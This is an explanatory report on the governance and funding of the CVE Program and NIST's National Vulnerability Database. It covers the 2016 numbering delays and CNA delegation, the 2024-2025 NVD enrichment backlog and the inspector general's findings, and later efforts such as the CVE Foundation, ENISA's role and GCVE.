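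These statutes support NIST's claim that it is supposed to do this sort of work. But the lawyers conceded that no single statute explicitly mandates the NVD, and none of the provisions they cited sets a deadline for enriching records or a minimum share to enrich. The funding was not secure either. The Department of Homeland Security helped pay for the database from the start, and in later years CISA did so through an agreement that had to be renewed each year, until CISA stopped paying in 2024.

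## 2015 to 2023: how CVE delegated its numbering

MITRE assigned 6,419 CVE numbers in 2015, down from nearly 8,000 in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Launches Pilot for Rapid Assignment of CVEs*. MITRE had changed the number format in January 2014 to allow more than 9,999 a year, but had not yet needed the extra digit. Meanwhile, researchers were waiting weeks or months for numbers, and some never got one.

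### Researchers without numbers

Kurt Seifried worked on product security at Red Hat and sat on the CVE Editorial Board. In March 2016 he told the Board, in *Regarding the Distributed Weakness Filing system* (Seifried, 2016), that many researchers had been largely unable to get CVE numbers for about six months. MITRE had told some of them that it did not cover the product, or did not cover web applications at all. It had turned others away because the vendor had declined to fix the flaw, although users especially need a warning when a flaw will never be fixed.

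Some of these refusals followed from a policy. SecAlerts' *The CVE Turns 21* explains that MITRE kept a list of the types of software it would cover so that its staff could concentrate on the most important products.

Steve Ragan, a journalist at CSO, tried to measure how much CVE was missing. According to Black Duck, a software security company, he used a separate database, VulnDB, which listed 14,914 flaws disclosed in 2015. Of these, 6,356 (43%) had no CVE number, including 130 in industrial control systems and 51 in medical devices. In Black Duck's *Closing the CVE gap*, a MITRE spokesperson replied that other databases define a vulnerability differently, so their totals differ. Other estimates were closer to 35%, but Board members agreed that there was a gap.

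SAP, which makes business software, accounted for 174 of the missing flaws. In *On the topic of MITRE/Board transparency* (2017), on the CVE Board mailing list, a critic wrote that attackers had broken into dozens of European companies through an SAP flaw disclosed in 2012, and that CVE added the flaw only after the break-ins made the news. A scanner that relied on CVE could not have warned those companies before then, though a CVE number would not have made them install a fix.

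In a statement of 21 March 2016, in the CVE Program's *2016 News &amp; Events (Archive)* (2016), MITRE's CVE team blamed an unanticipated surge of requests brought on by internet-connected devices. A surge could explain the long waits, but not why MITRE assigned fewer numbers in 2015 than in 2014. Black Duck recounts that researchers at AusCERT, an Australian security conference, pointed to a change of leadership at MITRE in 2015 and a new email-based system for handling reports.

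### The Distributed Weakness Filing project

Seifried and several other researchers set up an alternative, which he announced in *Distributed Weakness Filing (DWF) System* (2016). The project would let many organisations assign numbers, preferably the organisations closest to the people finding or handling the flaws. A researcher could ask one of these organisations for a number, or apply to the project by email or through GitHub.

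DWF copied CVE's format to stay compatible with it. A flaw that already had the number CVE-2000-1234 would automatically be DWF-2000-1234, so users would not need a new table to match the two numbers.

MITRE responded later that month with its own plan for faster numbering. The new numbers would have the form `CVE-CCCIII-YYYY-NNNN`, with codes for the country and the issuing organisation. Board members complained that MITRE had not consulted them, and experts worried that the format would break existing tools. Kent Landfield of Intel Security, a Board member, said it would "totally confuse the market". MITRE had withdrawn the proposal by 21 March, the day its pilot was due to start.

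In May 2016 the CVE Program made DWF a CNA for open-source software, which let it assign ordinary CVE numbers. This avoided a lasting split between two lists, but DWF had trouble delivering its records. Seifried (2017), in *curiosity for CVE-2016-10000*, confirmed that the project had not yet passed its assignments on to MITRE because it was still finishing a data format. The project closed in March 2019. Open Source Security's *It's time to fix CVE* (2021) called for its revival, arguing that the number of CVE entries had stopped growing and that companies such as GitHub and Snyk were creating their own identifiers.

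### More numbering authorities, more entries

CNAs had existed for years, but there were only 22 in early 2016. The CVE Program then began recruiting them much faster. The first two counts below come from Black Duck and the CVE Program, the 2019 count from MITRE, and the later ones from SecAlerts, Beardsley in *An inside look at what makes the CVE Program tick*, and runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*.

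| Date | Number of CNAs |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 22 |
| December 2016 | 47 |
| 2019 | 110 |
| July 2020 | 130 |
| About 2022 | More than 200 |
| About the end of 2025 | Nearly 500 |

CVE entries rose from 6,447 in 2016 to 14,714 in 2017. SecAlerts attributes the rise to MITRE dropping its limits on the types of software it covered and CNAs gaining the power to assign CVE numbers. The second claim is misleading, because companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat could already number their own flaws. But MITRE had still written all the entries itself, according to Chris Levendis, its project lead for CVE. By 2020, CNAs were writing about 60% of them.

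The jump probably came more from CVE cataloguing flaws it would previously have missed than from any sudden decline in software quality. CVE's 2017 total was close to the number of flaws VulnDB had listed for 2015.

In a December 2015 message to the CVE Editorial Board, a member who signed as "spaf", the nickname of Purdue's Eugene Spafford, doubted that any reform would last: "eventually any response will break under the load". He thought malware naming had already broken down this way, as the number of known families grew from 12 in 1987 to millions. Delegation reduced MITRE's workload, but NIST's analysts still had to enrich every additional entry for the NVD.

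### How a flaw gets a number

The programme arranged the growing number of CNAs in a hierarchy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) set out separate duties for ordinary CNAs, for the Roots above them and for a CNA of last resort. The main roles are now:

| Role | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | Numbers flaws within its scope and publishes the records | JFrog |
| Root | Recruits and supervises a group of CNAs, and hears complaints about them | Red Hat |
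| Top-Level Root | Supervises the Roots and CNAs in its part of the hierarchy | MITRE |
| CNA of last resort | Numbers flaws that no other CNA covers | MITRE |

To become a CNA, an organisation needs a public policy on disclosing vulnerabilities and a public place to announce them. Joining is voluntary, and CNAs may not charge for numbers. A vendor's scope usually covers its own products but can change. In December 2016 the security company McAfee became a CNA for its own products, which Intel had covered until then. Researchers can also be CNAs for flaws they find in other people's software, which is how JFrog could number the flaw in mcp-remote.

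A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder contacts the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the product's supplier. The programme's 2024 rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, say that this CNA must have "the first opportunity to assign".
2. The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it does, the CNA reserves a number.
3. When the flaw becomes public, the CNA publishes the record.
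4. If the number turns out to be a mistake, such as a duplicate, the CNA can change the record's status to "rejected".

Levendis reportedly said "There is no CVE fairy", meaning that somebody has to do this work for every entry. Beardsley, a Board member who recalls the remark, advises finders to supply the product name, version, type of flaw and a plain prose description.

A CNA that isn't the supplier has an extra step. VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* explains that VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, first asks the responsible CNA whether it accepts, rejects or disputes the report. If the responsible CNA accepts the report, it takes over the whole case.

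If no CNA covers the product, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort. MITRE also accepts requests when the supplier will not request a number or cannot be reached, provided the claim is valid and the flaw has no number yet. Some Roots have their own CNA of last resort. Red Hat, for example, runs one for its part of the hierarchy (Red Hat, 2025).

### When people disagree

The CVE Program (2022) introduced a dispute policy in September 2022. A complaint about a record goes first to the CNA responsible for it. Anyone who does not accept the outcome can take the complaint to the Root, then to the Top-Level Root, and finally to the Council of Roots. A contested record can be tagged "disputed", temporarily or permanently, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. The record stays public, so readers can see that someone objects to it, but they still have to work out who is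 right.

People can also complain when a CNA refuses to assign a number. Red Hat, which hears appeals as a Root, lists such refusals as a ground for appeal, along with slow replies and late records. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which a vendor and another CNA disagreed about whether a researcher had found a vulnerability. The other CNA took the matter to MITRE and eventually published the record itself. The vendor's refusal was therefore not final, but the researcher needed a second organisation to pursue the case.

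Vendors sometimes have good reasons to refuse a CVE number. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who posts as bagder, has described a dispute that a reporter escalated to MITRE. The curl team, which had been a CNA for two years by then, had decided that the circumstances of the flaw did not justify a number. Another developer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". If CNAs had to number every reported problem, users would have to sort through more entries about problems that could not hurt them.

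### The cost of letting vendors decide

A vendor that numbers its own flaws has a conflict of interest, since each entry is a public record of a mistake in its product. Ragan's figures for 2015 suggest that CNAs did not always number all their flaws. Adobe, Apple, Cisco, HP, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle were all CNAs, and together they had 242 disclosed flaws without numbers. But this was less than 4% of the missing numbers Ragan found. Most of the gap seems to have been in products these companies did not control, so recruiting more CNAs was a reasonable way to reduce it.

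Quality is another problem. In 2014 the number CVE-2014-8730 was given to a flaw in the networking company F5's products that was related to POODLE, an attack on encrypted connections. According to the notes, other companies' products should have their own numbers. IBM, Cisco and HP used F5's number anyway, so their customers might have seen that the record concerned F5 equipment and ignored a flaw in their own.

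More recent records have had problems too. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a security firm, complained that a report of a flaw in a WordPress plugin had a CVE number but lacked the details needed to check it. The code changes suggested to the firm that there had never been a vulnerability. After trying the dispute process, the firm concluded that it was broken. Even accurate records varied when Beardsley described the system, because CNAs could choose whether to include extra information such as patch advice.

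Defenders of delegation can reply that a vendor knows its product better than MITRE does, and that the old system left thousands of flaws without an entry. A bad record can at least be corrected. The safeguards work best when an outsider can reproduce the flaw and is patient enough to appeal. Those conditions may be harder to meet when companies such as Google and Microsoft, both CNAs, assess reports about their own AI products.

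### The congressional inquiry

The House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected that the delays had deeper causes than a surge in requests. In March 2017 it wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and MITRE to ask for CVE's contracts and any analyses of how the programme was doing. Thomas Millar, a DHS official on the CVE Board, told the board's other members that the committee had no oversight responsibilities for his department, and called the letter "a respectful request for information".

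The documents showed that CVE had lost most of its funding just as demand was growing. It received $6.7 million in 2012, $1.7 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2016, according to Defense Daily. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018) adds that DHS had awarded or modified the contract arrangement 30 times in nearly seven years. The committee concluded that unstable funding and management were primarily to blame for the crisis. That conclusion fits the fall in assignments in 2015 better than MITRE's explanation does, but both could be true, because a surge in requests is harder to handle on a shrinking budget.

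Nobody seems to have been watching the programme closely. MeriTalk reports that DHS gave the House committee no analyses of CVE, and that MITRE produced only three slide decks, the latest from 2015. CyberScoop's *House panel rips CVE contracting and oversight policies* quotes letters in which the committee's leaders wrote that the lack of regular reviews had "allowed small problems to fester".

In August 2018 they made two recommendations:

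- DHS should give CVE its own line in the department's annual budget. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want the Cyber Vulnerabilities Register Improved* (2018) explains the reasoning, which was that short contracts forced the programme to choose projects it could finish before the money ran out.
- DHS and MITRE should review the programme every two years.

By then the CVE Program had more CNAs and twice as many entries. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee's leaders argued in *Letters to DHS and MITRE Corporation Regarding CVE Program Recommendations* that many of the reforms had addressed symptoms and left the contracts and weak oversight in place. Two industry groups, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Cybersecurity Coalition, supported the recommendations. DHS declined to comment publicly.

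Outsiders struggled to find out what happened next. In *DHS*, the researcher Brian Martin (2020) describes a public records request he filed in 2020 to learn how much the department had paid for CVE in 2019. DHS searched for the contract number he had found and got no results. Martin said that CVE had no separate budget line, but his source was the committee's 2018 letter, which is weak evidence about later years. CVE still depended on a contract in April 2025, when that contract nearly ran out, and a 2026 proposal to write the programme into law did not get a vote in the full House (Government Executive, 2026).

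## 2024 and 2025: the NVD backlog

Until 2024, NIST's NVD analysts generally kept up with the CVE List, which gained 28,818 records in 2023, or about 2,400 a month (Gamblin, 2025). In mid-February 2024 they almost stopped analysing records. New CVE records still appeared in the NVD automatically, but most now had no severity score, weakness type or product statement from NIST. In March NIST analysed 199 of the 3,370 records it received, according to The Record's *Vulnerability database backlog due to increased volume, changes in 'support,' NIST says* (2024).

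Users noticed quickly. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, said his staff were relying on industry alerts and social media to decide which flaws to deal with. Cisco Talos (2024) pointed out that a recent flaw in the xz utility, which defenders had caught before attackers could use it, still had no weakness type on 10 April. Some companies also had a legal problem. README's *NIST vulnerability bottleneck underscores fragility of software security* explains that FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires NVD data for assessing vulnerabilities, and nobody could say how to comply without it.

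The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General gave the fullest account of the causes in a May 2026 report. NIST had lost its contractor and about half of the NVD's funding within a few months.

### The contract

The analysts who enrich records are contractors, and NIST gets nearly all of them from one company. The contract was reserved for small businesses, so the company could not compete for the renewal after a larger one bought it in January 2021. According to the inspector general, NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, so they had 19 months to find a replacement before February 2024. They did not have one until May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

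The replacement was Analygence, a Maryland company. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reports that the award was worth $865,657 and ran to December, with an option to extend it into July 2025 for a total of almost $1.8 million. NIST had already given Analygence a $125 million contract for wider cybersecurity work in December 2023. The May award was probably an order under that contract. If so, NIST had a way to hire analysts before the old contract ended, but lacked the order and the money to pay for it.

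### The money

In fiscal 2023, CISA gave NIST nearly $3.8 million for the NVD, about half of the database's total funding. It did not renew the funding agreement for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. A CISA spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive only that the agency continuously assessed how best to allocate its limited resources.

Enrichment continued for more than four months after CISA's funding ended, and stopped because the contract ended. The loss of funding probably made the gap longer, because NIST's leadership did not transfer extra funds for a new contract until more than a month after the stoppage.

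The inspector general and NIST disagree about why this took so long. The inspector general found that the head of the division in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money and cited competing priorities. NIST's lawyers replied that the division did ask, at a time when the budget for NIST's laboratory programmes had fallen by about $20 million. They listed two one-off payments, $2.285 million in fiscal 2024 and $2 million in fiscal 2025. The lawyers did not say when the division made its requests, and the inspector general kept the finding in the final report. Both accounts could be true if the division asked only after the work had stopped.

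The payments covered part of the loss. If NIST's own contribution stayed the same, the NVD had about 20% less to spend in fiscal 2024 than the year before. In March 2024 Kevin Stine, the director of the NIST laboratory that runs the NVD, told the federal Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board that NIST tried not to depend on money from other agencies, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

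### What NIST told its users

NIST explained the backlog in stages. Its first notice, dated 13 February in *NVD News* (2024), announced "some temporary delays in analysis efforts" while NIST set up a consortium to improve the programme. The notice did not mention the contract or CISA.

At the advisory board's meeting on 20 March, Matthew Scholl, the head of NIST's Computer Security Division, described "a slight scale down". NIST analysed about 6% of new records that month. Scholl also said that the Linux kernel team had sent 2,000 to 4,000 CVE records within a couple of days. This seems inconsistent with the publication dates. In Gamblin's count, the ten busiest days of 2024 all came in April or later, and the tenth had 333 records, so no day before April had more than that.

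Tanya Brewer, the NVD's programme manager, spoke a week later at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference. She called the story "long, convoluted and very administrivia", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils New Consortium to Operate National Vulnerability Database* (2024), and blamed a "perfect storm". CyberScoop's *Plan to resuscitate beleaguered vulnerability database draws criticism* reports that she also mentioned budget cuts and a staff that had never exceeded 21 people, while email to the programme had tripled since early 2020. README reports that NIST's managers also mentioned a contractor finishing its work. Outsiders had already guessed that a contract was ending.

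None of this was in NIST's *NVD Program Announcement* (2024). The version of 25 April attributed the backlog to an increase in software and "a change in interagency support". Software was increasing, but that could not explain a sudden halt, since publications rose only from 2,593 in January to 2,778 in February. At the end of May a NIST spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that the change in support was CISA ending its funding of about $3.7 million a year, and that NIST had "made up for that loss" with its own money. NIST's lawyers wrote in 2026 that the replacement funds did not cover the full deficit.

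In June 2024, Dark Reading's *NIST Commits to Plan to Resume NVD Work* called the origin of the problem "largely a mystery". By April 2025, Brewer was speaking openly about the end of the old contract and the departure of the whole team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* (2025).

Lorenc helped organise an open letter to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce, sent on 12 April 2024 with about 50 signatures. Its signatories, who included people from Google and Okta, asked for an investigation into NIST's silence and enough money to restore the service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Pros Urge US Congress to Help NIST Restore NVD Operation* lists their other proposals:

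- As a stopgap, NIST should pass on the data that CNAs supply, and rescore a flaw only if the CNA's data looked wrong.
- The NVD should have sustained funding and keep running through government shutdowns.
- A single body should own and operate it, even if industry helps.

Lorenc argued that a consortium would only add bureaucracy. Brewer had expected the consortium to be running within two weeks of the March conference, but NIST had dropped the plan by April 2025 because it was too "labor-intensive". The stopgap fared better, and in June 2025, 14 months after the letter, NIST adopted a "gap-filling" approach under which its analysts would not score a flaw's severity if someone else already had. The letter's organiser told the inspector general that neither NIST nor the Department of Commerce had ever replied.

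The inspector general later surveyed the people who had signed the letter of complaint. Of those who answered, 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST gave updates on the backlog, and 75% said they relied on the NVD less than before. These figures are weak evidence about users in general, because people who sign such a letter are not typical users. More telling, 80% of this group still agreed that the NVD provided data they could not get elsewhere.

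NIST's own website provides better evidence of poor communication. From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's dashboard showed inaccurate figures for how many vulnerabilities it had received and how many were being analyzed. At the end of 2025, NIST's latest update on the backlog was more than nine months old.

### Why the backlog kept growing

On 29 May 2024 NIST announced that it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. Simple arithmetic shows how hard this would be:

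next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new records − records processed

The backlog was about 13,000 records at the start of June. Gamblin counted 11,626 new records from June to September, so to clear it by the end of September NIST had to process about 24,626 records in four months, or about 6,157 a month. The inspector general calculated about 6,200. The table shows the formula applied to three constant processing rates.

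| End of month, 2024 | New records | Backlog at 3,000 a month | Backlog at 5,000 a month | Backlog at 6,157 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3,080 | 13,080 | 11,080 | 9,923 |
| July | 3,124 | 13,204 | 9,204 | 6,890 |
| August | 2,900 | 13,104 | 7,104 | 3,633 |
| September | 2,522 | 12,626 | 4,626 | 0 |

If NIST had processed 3,000 records a month, slightly more than the NVD's usual rate before the stoppage, the backlog would barely have changed. NIST did not process more than 5,000 in any month through the end of 2025. The inspector general estimated that even with every analyst fully trained and working only on enrichment, NIST could have processed about 5,300 a month, which would have left about 3,400 records unprocessed at the deadline.

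The real rate was much lower. *Missing Vulnerability Data* (2024), by Fortress, which sells information on supply chain risk, put it at about 21 records a day in June, when by its own calculation NIST needed 214. Fortress expected the pace to pick up and forecast a recovery between October 2024 and March 2025. The pace picked up, but the backlog grew to about 17,000 in August 2024 and 25,000 in March 2025.

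NIST conceded in November 2024 that its estimate had been "optimistic". It blamed the format of data from outside suppliers, which its systems could not import efficiently. This was a real obstacle, but the deadline already required NIST to work much faster than it ever had. The inspector general found that NIST had no internal plan for meeting the deadline and no strategic plan for the NVD.

By November NIST also had a full team again, so the contract gap no longer explained why the backlog kept growing. The team was back to its old speed, but that was now too slow because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it* (2025) quotes NIST as expecting them to keep rising.

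NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 3,500 a month and 45% more than in any earlier year. The backlog still ended the year at more than 27,000. The inspector general projected over 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, or 5,000 a month. NIST would have to match its best month every month just to stop the backlog growing. To clear it within the year, NIST would need to enrich about 7,250 records a month.

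NIST could process more records by hiring more analysts or by spending less time on each one. The inspector general found several places where NIST could have saved time.

### Late work on exploited flaws

NIST said throughout that it was prioritizing the most serious flaws, including the exploited flaws in CISA's KEV Catalog. In November 2024 it reported that it had cleared all the KEV flaws from the backlog and was processing new ones as they came in.

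The inspector general tested this on 226 vulnerabilities that CISA added to the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025, before NIST had analysed them. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them, about 77.

The inspector general chose the one-day limit because NIST had not set one. The result does not show how late the records were, and a two-day delay matters much less than a ten-day one to an agency with two weeks to repair a flaw. The sample also leaves out exploited flaws that NIST had analysed before CISA listed them. So NIST's statement that it always gave these flaws priority may be true, but its analysts had no deadline.

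### Do severity scores need a second opinion?

By August 2025, nearly 80% of CVE Program participants were sending scores with their records, and CISA was scoring records that arrived without one. The inspector general asked whether a separate score from NIST was still worth the effort.

Three of the office's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities with CVSS 3.1, with two people scoring each one separately. They managed to analyse 69. Both people gave the same eight answers, and so produced the same vector, in only 8 cases (12%). The office also tried an AI model and found a similar level of inconsistency.

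This is a strict test, because one different answer out of eight counts as a failure. If two scorers agreed on each answer 77% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical vectors only about 12% of the time. Two different vectors can also give the same score, or scores close enough that a patching team would treat the flaw the same way.

CyberScoop's *Federal audit reveals NIST’s NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication* (2026) reported that NIST's scores matched those of independent evaluators 12% of the time, but that figure came from comparing the inspector general's own specialists with one another, and NIST's analysts were not involved. NIST pointed out that its analysts receive several months of training and that a second person checks every score.

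NIST and the inspector general drew opposite conclusions from the same result. NIST said the disagreement showed why one trained team should score everything by one method, so that users can compare flaws from different vendors. The inspector general replied that a vendor may know things about its product that aren't public, while NIST's analysts see only public information. NIST also said that vendors' scores could be biased, but gave the inspector general no evidence. The concern is still reasonable. Cisco Talos had warned in 2024 that researchers might exaggerate the severity of flaws they found to get more credit.

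The inspector general estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by keeping its scoring to a minimum. In December 2025, six months after the gap-filling approach began, the inspector general's office still found that NIST had scored some flaws that already had a score.

### Two agencies, one contractor

CISA started its own enrichment programme, called Vulnrichment, in May 2024. It had already enriched 1,300 records when it announced the project, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Vulnrichment* page describes the process:

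1. CISA's analysts answer three questions about each new flaw. Is there a public method of attack, or a known attack? Could an attacker automate it? Would it give the attacker partial or total control?
2. If the answers suggest a higher risk, the analysts look for a missing weakness type, severity score or product name, and fill it in where they have enough evidence.
3. They put their additions in a separate part of the CVE record and never overwrite the CNA's data. If the CNA later supplies the missing information, CISA withdraws its own.

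CISA's three answers in the mcp-remote record are the kind of data that the first step produces. CISA didn't need to add a weakness type or a score because JFrog had already supplied both. The record also lacks product statements. CISA had stopped writing them in December 2024, partly because they took up most of its analysts' enrichment time, and NIST, the only remaining government source, had not analysed the record.

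CISA had invited NIST to collaborate on the programme and make a joint announcement, but NIST did neither. The NVD's website began to display CISA's severity scores and weakness types in July 2024, with credit to CISA. But NIST's internal system required analysts to complete every field before publishing a record, and could not mark individual fields as CISA's work. NIST was unwilling to present CISA's data as its own, so its analysts did not use the data to finish records until March 2025. The inspector general accepted that NIST had a reason to be clear about sources, but judged that holding back the data had delayed the work for little benefit, since both agencies relied on the same public information.

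From May 2024 to December 2025, the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 enrichment activities. An activity is one step for one vulnerability, such as choosing its weakness type, so fewer vulnerabilities were involved. Some activities overlapped because CISA published its work while an NVD analyst was still working on the same vulnerability. Both agencies also used the same contractor, Analygence. In June 2024, Jericho filed public records requests to find out whether the government was paying Analygence twice for the same work (*2024 NIST / ANALYGENCE FOIA Results*, 2024).

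The inspector general estimated that the duplication cost NIST about $200,000, or just under $10 an activity. This covers only direct spending on the duplicated steps, not overheads. The amount is small beside the $3.8 million a year that CISA had withdrawn, and ending the duplication would not have closed the gap between arrivals and output.

NIST could save more time on product statements, the slowest part of enrichment. Vendors had to email each request to add a name to NIST's product dictionary, and an analyst processed it by hand. In March 2024, Brewer said the programme's answer to an offer of 74,000 entries would be "Oh please don't", but she wanted it to be yes within a year. NIST was still developing the tool for this when the inspector general's review ended in 2026.

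### NIST's reply

NIST agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a strategic plan, a target date for clearing the backlog and immediate coordination with CISA. But its lawyers rejected much of the reasoning. They argued that the draft report was unfair and incomplete because it left out NIST's legal duties and cast doubt on its intentions. They also answered the charge of duplication by saying that CISA had started a programme that duplicated work the law assigned to NIST.

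The lawyers pointed out that the contract had lapsed just as AI use was spreading and people were finding many more vulnerabilities. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. This is good evidence that NIST faced a harder job than its critics acknowledged, and it helps explain why the backlog outlasted the staff shortage. It is a weaker excuse for the missing plan, because the growth averaged about 29% a year over five years and NIST could see it coming well before February 2024.

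The inspector general added some material on the statutes to the final report but withdrew none of its main findings. It replied that its purpose had been to judge how well NIST managed the database from October 2023 to December 2025, and that documents supported its findings on the causes, the capacity and the delays. By then NIST had conceded the largest practical point by announcing on 15 April 2026, two weeks after the date of the draft report, that it would no longer try to enrich every vulnerability.

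## 2025 and 2026: the CVE contract scare, rival catalogues and a proposed law

On 15 April 2025, while NIST was working through the NVD backlog, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract within hours, but several groups have since tried to make CVE less dependent on a single US contract.

### Two days in April

Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, gave the warning in a letter to the CVE Board. He wrote that the "current contracting pathway" for CVE and related programmes, including CWE, would expire on Wednesday 16 April, according to Security Affairs' *CISA’s 11-Month extension ensures continuity of MITRE’s CVE Program* (2025). He expected a break in service to affect vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. It would also have harmed the NVD, which takes its records from CVE.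 Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) and other outlets reported his warning the same day.

CISA used an option to extend the contract on Tuesday night, according to Virginia Business (2025). Computer Weekly (2025) quotes a statement from Barsoum that CISA had "identified incremental funding" as of Wednesday morning. Perhaps CISA made the decision at night and confirmed the money a few hours later. It announced the extension on Wednesday, and the service continued without a break.

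Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the agreement was worth $57.8 million and included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, which made the extension 11 months long. The money seems to cover CWE and other programmes as well, so the cost of CVE alone is unclear.

The option was already in the contract, so CISA needed only a few hours to exercise it and did not have to find a new operator or negotiate a new agreement. NIST had no such option when its contract for NVD analysts ended in February 2024, and it took about three months to hire a replacement. But CVE still came within a day of stopping because CISA had not yet made a fairly simple decision.

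A CISA official quoted in Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) blamed the delay on a "broad internal contracting review". Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* describes an "efficiency-driven purge" of contracts at CISA during the same period. Neither account suggests that CISA considered CVE on its merits and decided to end it.

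### The contract since March 2026

CVE continued to operate after the extension ran out on 16 March 2026. The CISA official said the agency had kept MITRE as the operator, but gave no price, length or end date for the new arrangement. Tod Beardsley, the CVE Board member, wrote for the security company runZero (2026) that CISA pays for the programme "on a year-to-year basis". If the current contract runs for a year from March, CISA will face the same decision in March 2027.

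Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response branch, said in August 2026 that CISA and the Department of Homeland Security had kept CVE running for more than 26 years without a lapse. Some of the credit belongs to other agencies, since the NSA and NIST were among CVE's early sponsors. The record suggests that the government will rescue CVE if it has to. But the service can get worse even while the contract stays in force, as it did in 2015 and 2016, when MITRE left many researchers without CVE numbers.

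### The CVE Foundation

On 16 April 2025 a group of CVE Board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that wants to take over the programme's governance. Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) describes the Foundation's aim as keeping CVE stable and independent. The handover would also change who pays for the programme, but it could leave the existing list and numbers alone, and patching teams might not notice it if it went smoothly.

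The Foundation can't arrange a clean handover without the cooperation of CISA and MITRE, because MITRE runs the programme's systems under its contract with CISA. Anyone may copy the CVE List, but if the Foundation published a copy and started adding its own entries, there would be two lists, and every CNA would have to decide where to send its records.

It also needs money. Several funders would be safer than one, since the programme could survive if any of them left. But the list is free, so a company that depends on it can hope its competitors will pay.

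*Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on vulnerability disclosure policy, reported in February that the Foundation was still preparing to operate and looking for varied sources of funding. By August, 16 months after its launch, the Foundation had offered a plan for the CVE programme, but MITRE still ran it and CISA was still its only federal sponsor.

### The European Union's database

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) runs the European Vulnerability Database, which gives each flaw its own number. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services, told the same audience as Cerkovnik that the database relies on CVE identifiers and does not compete with them. The database gives European users another place to look up a flaw, which is useful when the NVD is late. But if CVE stopped issuing numbers, ENISA would have to change how the database works.

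ENISA has also taken on more work within the CVE Program. It became a CNA in 2024, before the contract scare. In November 2025 it became a Root, which supervises other CNAs, and by August 2026 it had begun to bring European organisations under its supervision. Europe then had about a fifth of the programme's more than 530 CNAs.

Carvalho said that ENISA wanted to become a Top-Level Root "in the coming months", which would put it on the same level as CISA and MITRE. He described a federated system in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each look after the CNAs near them. This would spread the work of training CNAs and checking their records. The change would not by itself protect CVE from another contract scare, because the regional organisations would still send their records to a central list that MITRE runs with US money.

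### GCVE and its independent authorities

In GCVE, organisations called GCVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, much as CNAs do for CVE, but without a central programme that controls the numbering. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) launched GCVE's public database on 7 January 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

Each GCVE number includes an identifier for the authority that issued it, so authorities can number flaws without consulting each other and never produce the same number. An existing number such as CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224, where the zero shows that it came from CVE. Someone still has to make sure that no two authorities share an identifier, but this takes one decision per authority rather than one per flaw.

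By late 2026 GCVE had a working database. In November its page for the mcp-remote flaw showed the CVE record, the NVD's copy and a current forecast of exploitation. The database is therefore a useful second source if one of the American sites is down. But most of the information on that page came from the older system, so the page is not yet good evidence that GCVE could replace CVE. For GCVE to take over, suppliers and researchers would have to report new flaws to its authorities first.

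The Distributed Weakness Filing project of 2016 tried something similar and closed after three years, but GCVE has the backing of an established incident response centre.

### Several numbers for one flaw

A flaw can have several numbers without causing much trouble if one of them connects the others, as the CVE number does for the mcp-remote flaw. If CVE had stopped on 16 April 2025, a flaw found the next day could have received separate numbers from the EU, GitHub and Snyk, with no common number to connect them. Somebody would then have had to match the entries by hand, as Mann and Christey did with the NFS flaws in 1999.

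GCVE's format prevents two flaws from getting the same number, but a single flaw can still get more than one. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to authority 500 and the supplier reports it to authority 600. The flaw could be listed as both GCVE-500-2027-0001 and GCVE-600-2027-0001. A company whose scanner uses the first number and whose supplier uses the second may think it has two problems. After it installs the fix, one of the two alerts stays open.

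The opposite mistake, treating entries for two different flaws as the same, is more dangerous because the company may fix one flaw and close the alert for both.

Matching entries is even harder if the lists count vulnerabilities differently. Under CVE's early counting rule, two buffer overflows in the same versions of a program shared an entry. Another authority might reasonably give each overflow its own entry, so one CVE entry would match two on the other list. A table linking the lists would need to show which part of each entry a link refers to.

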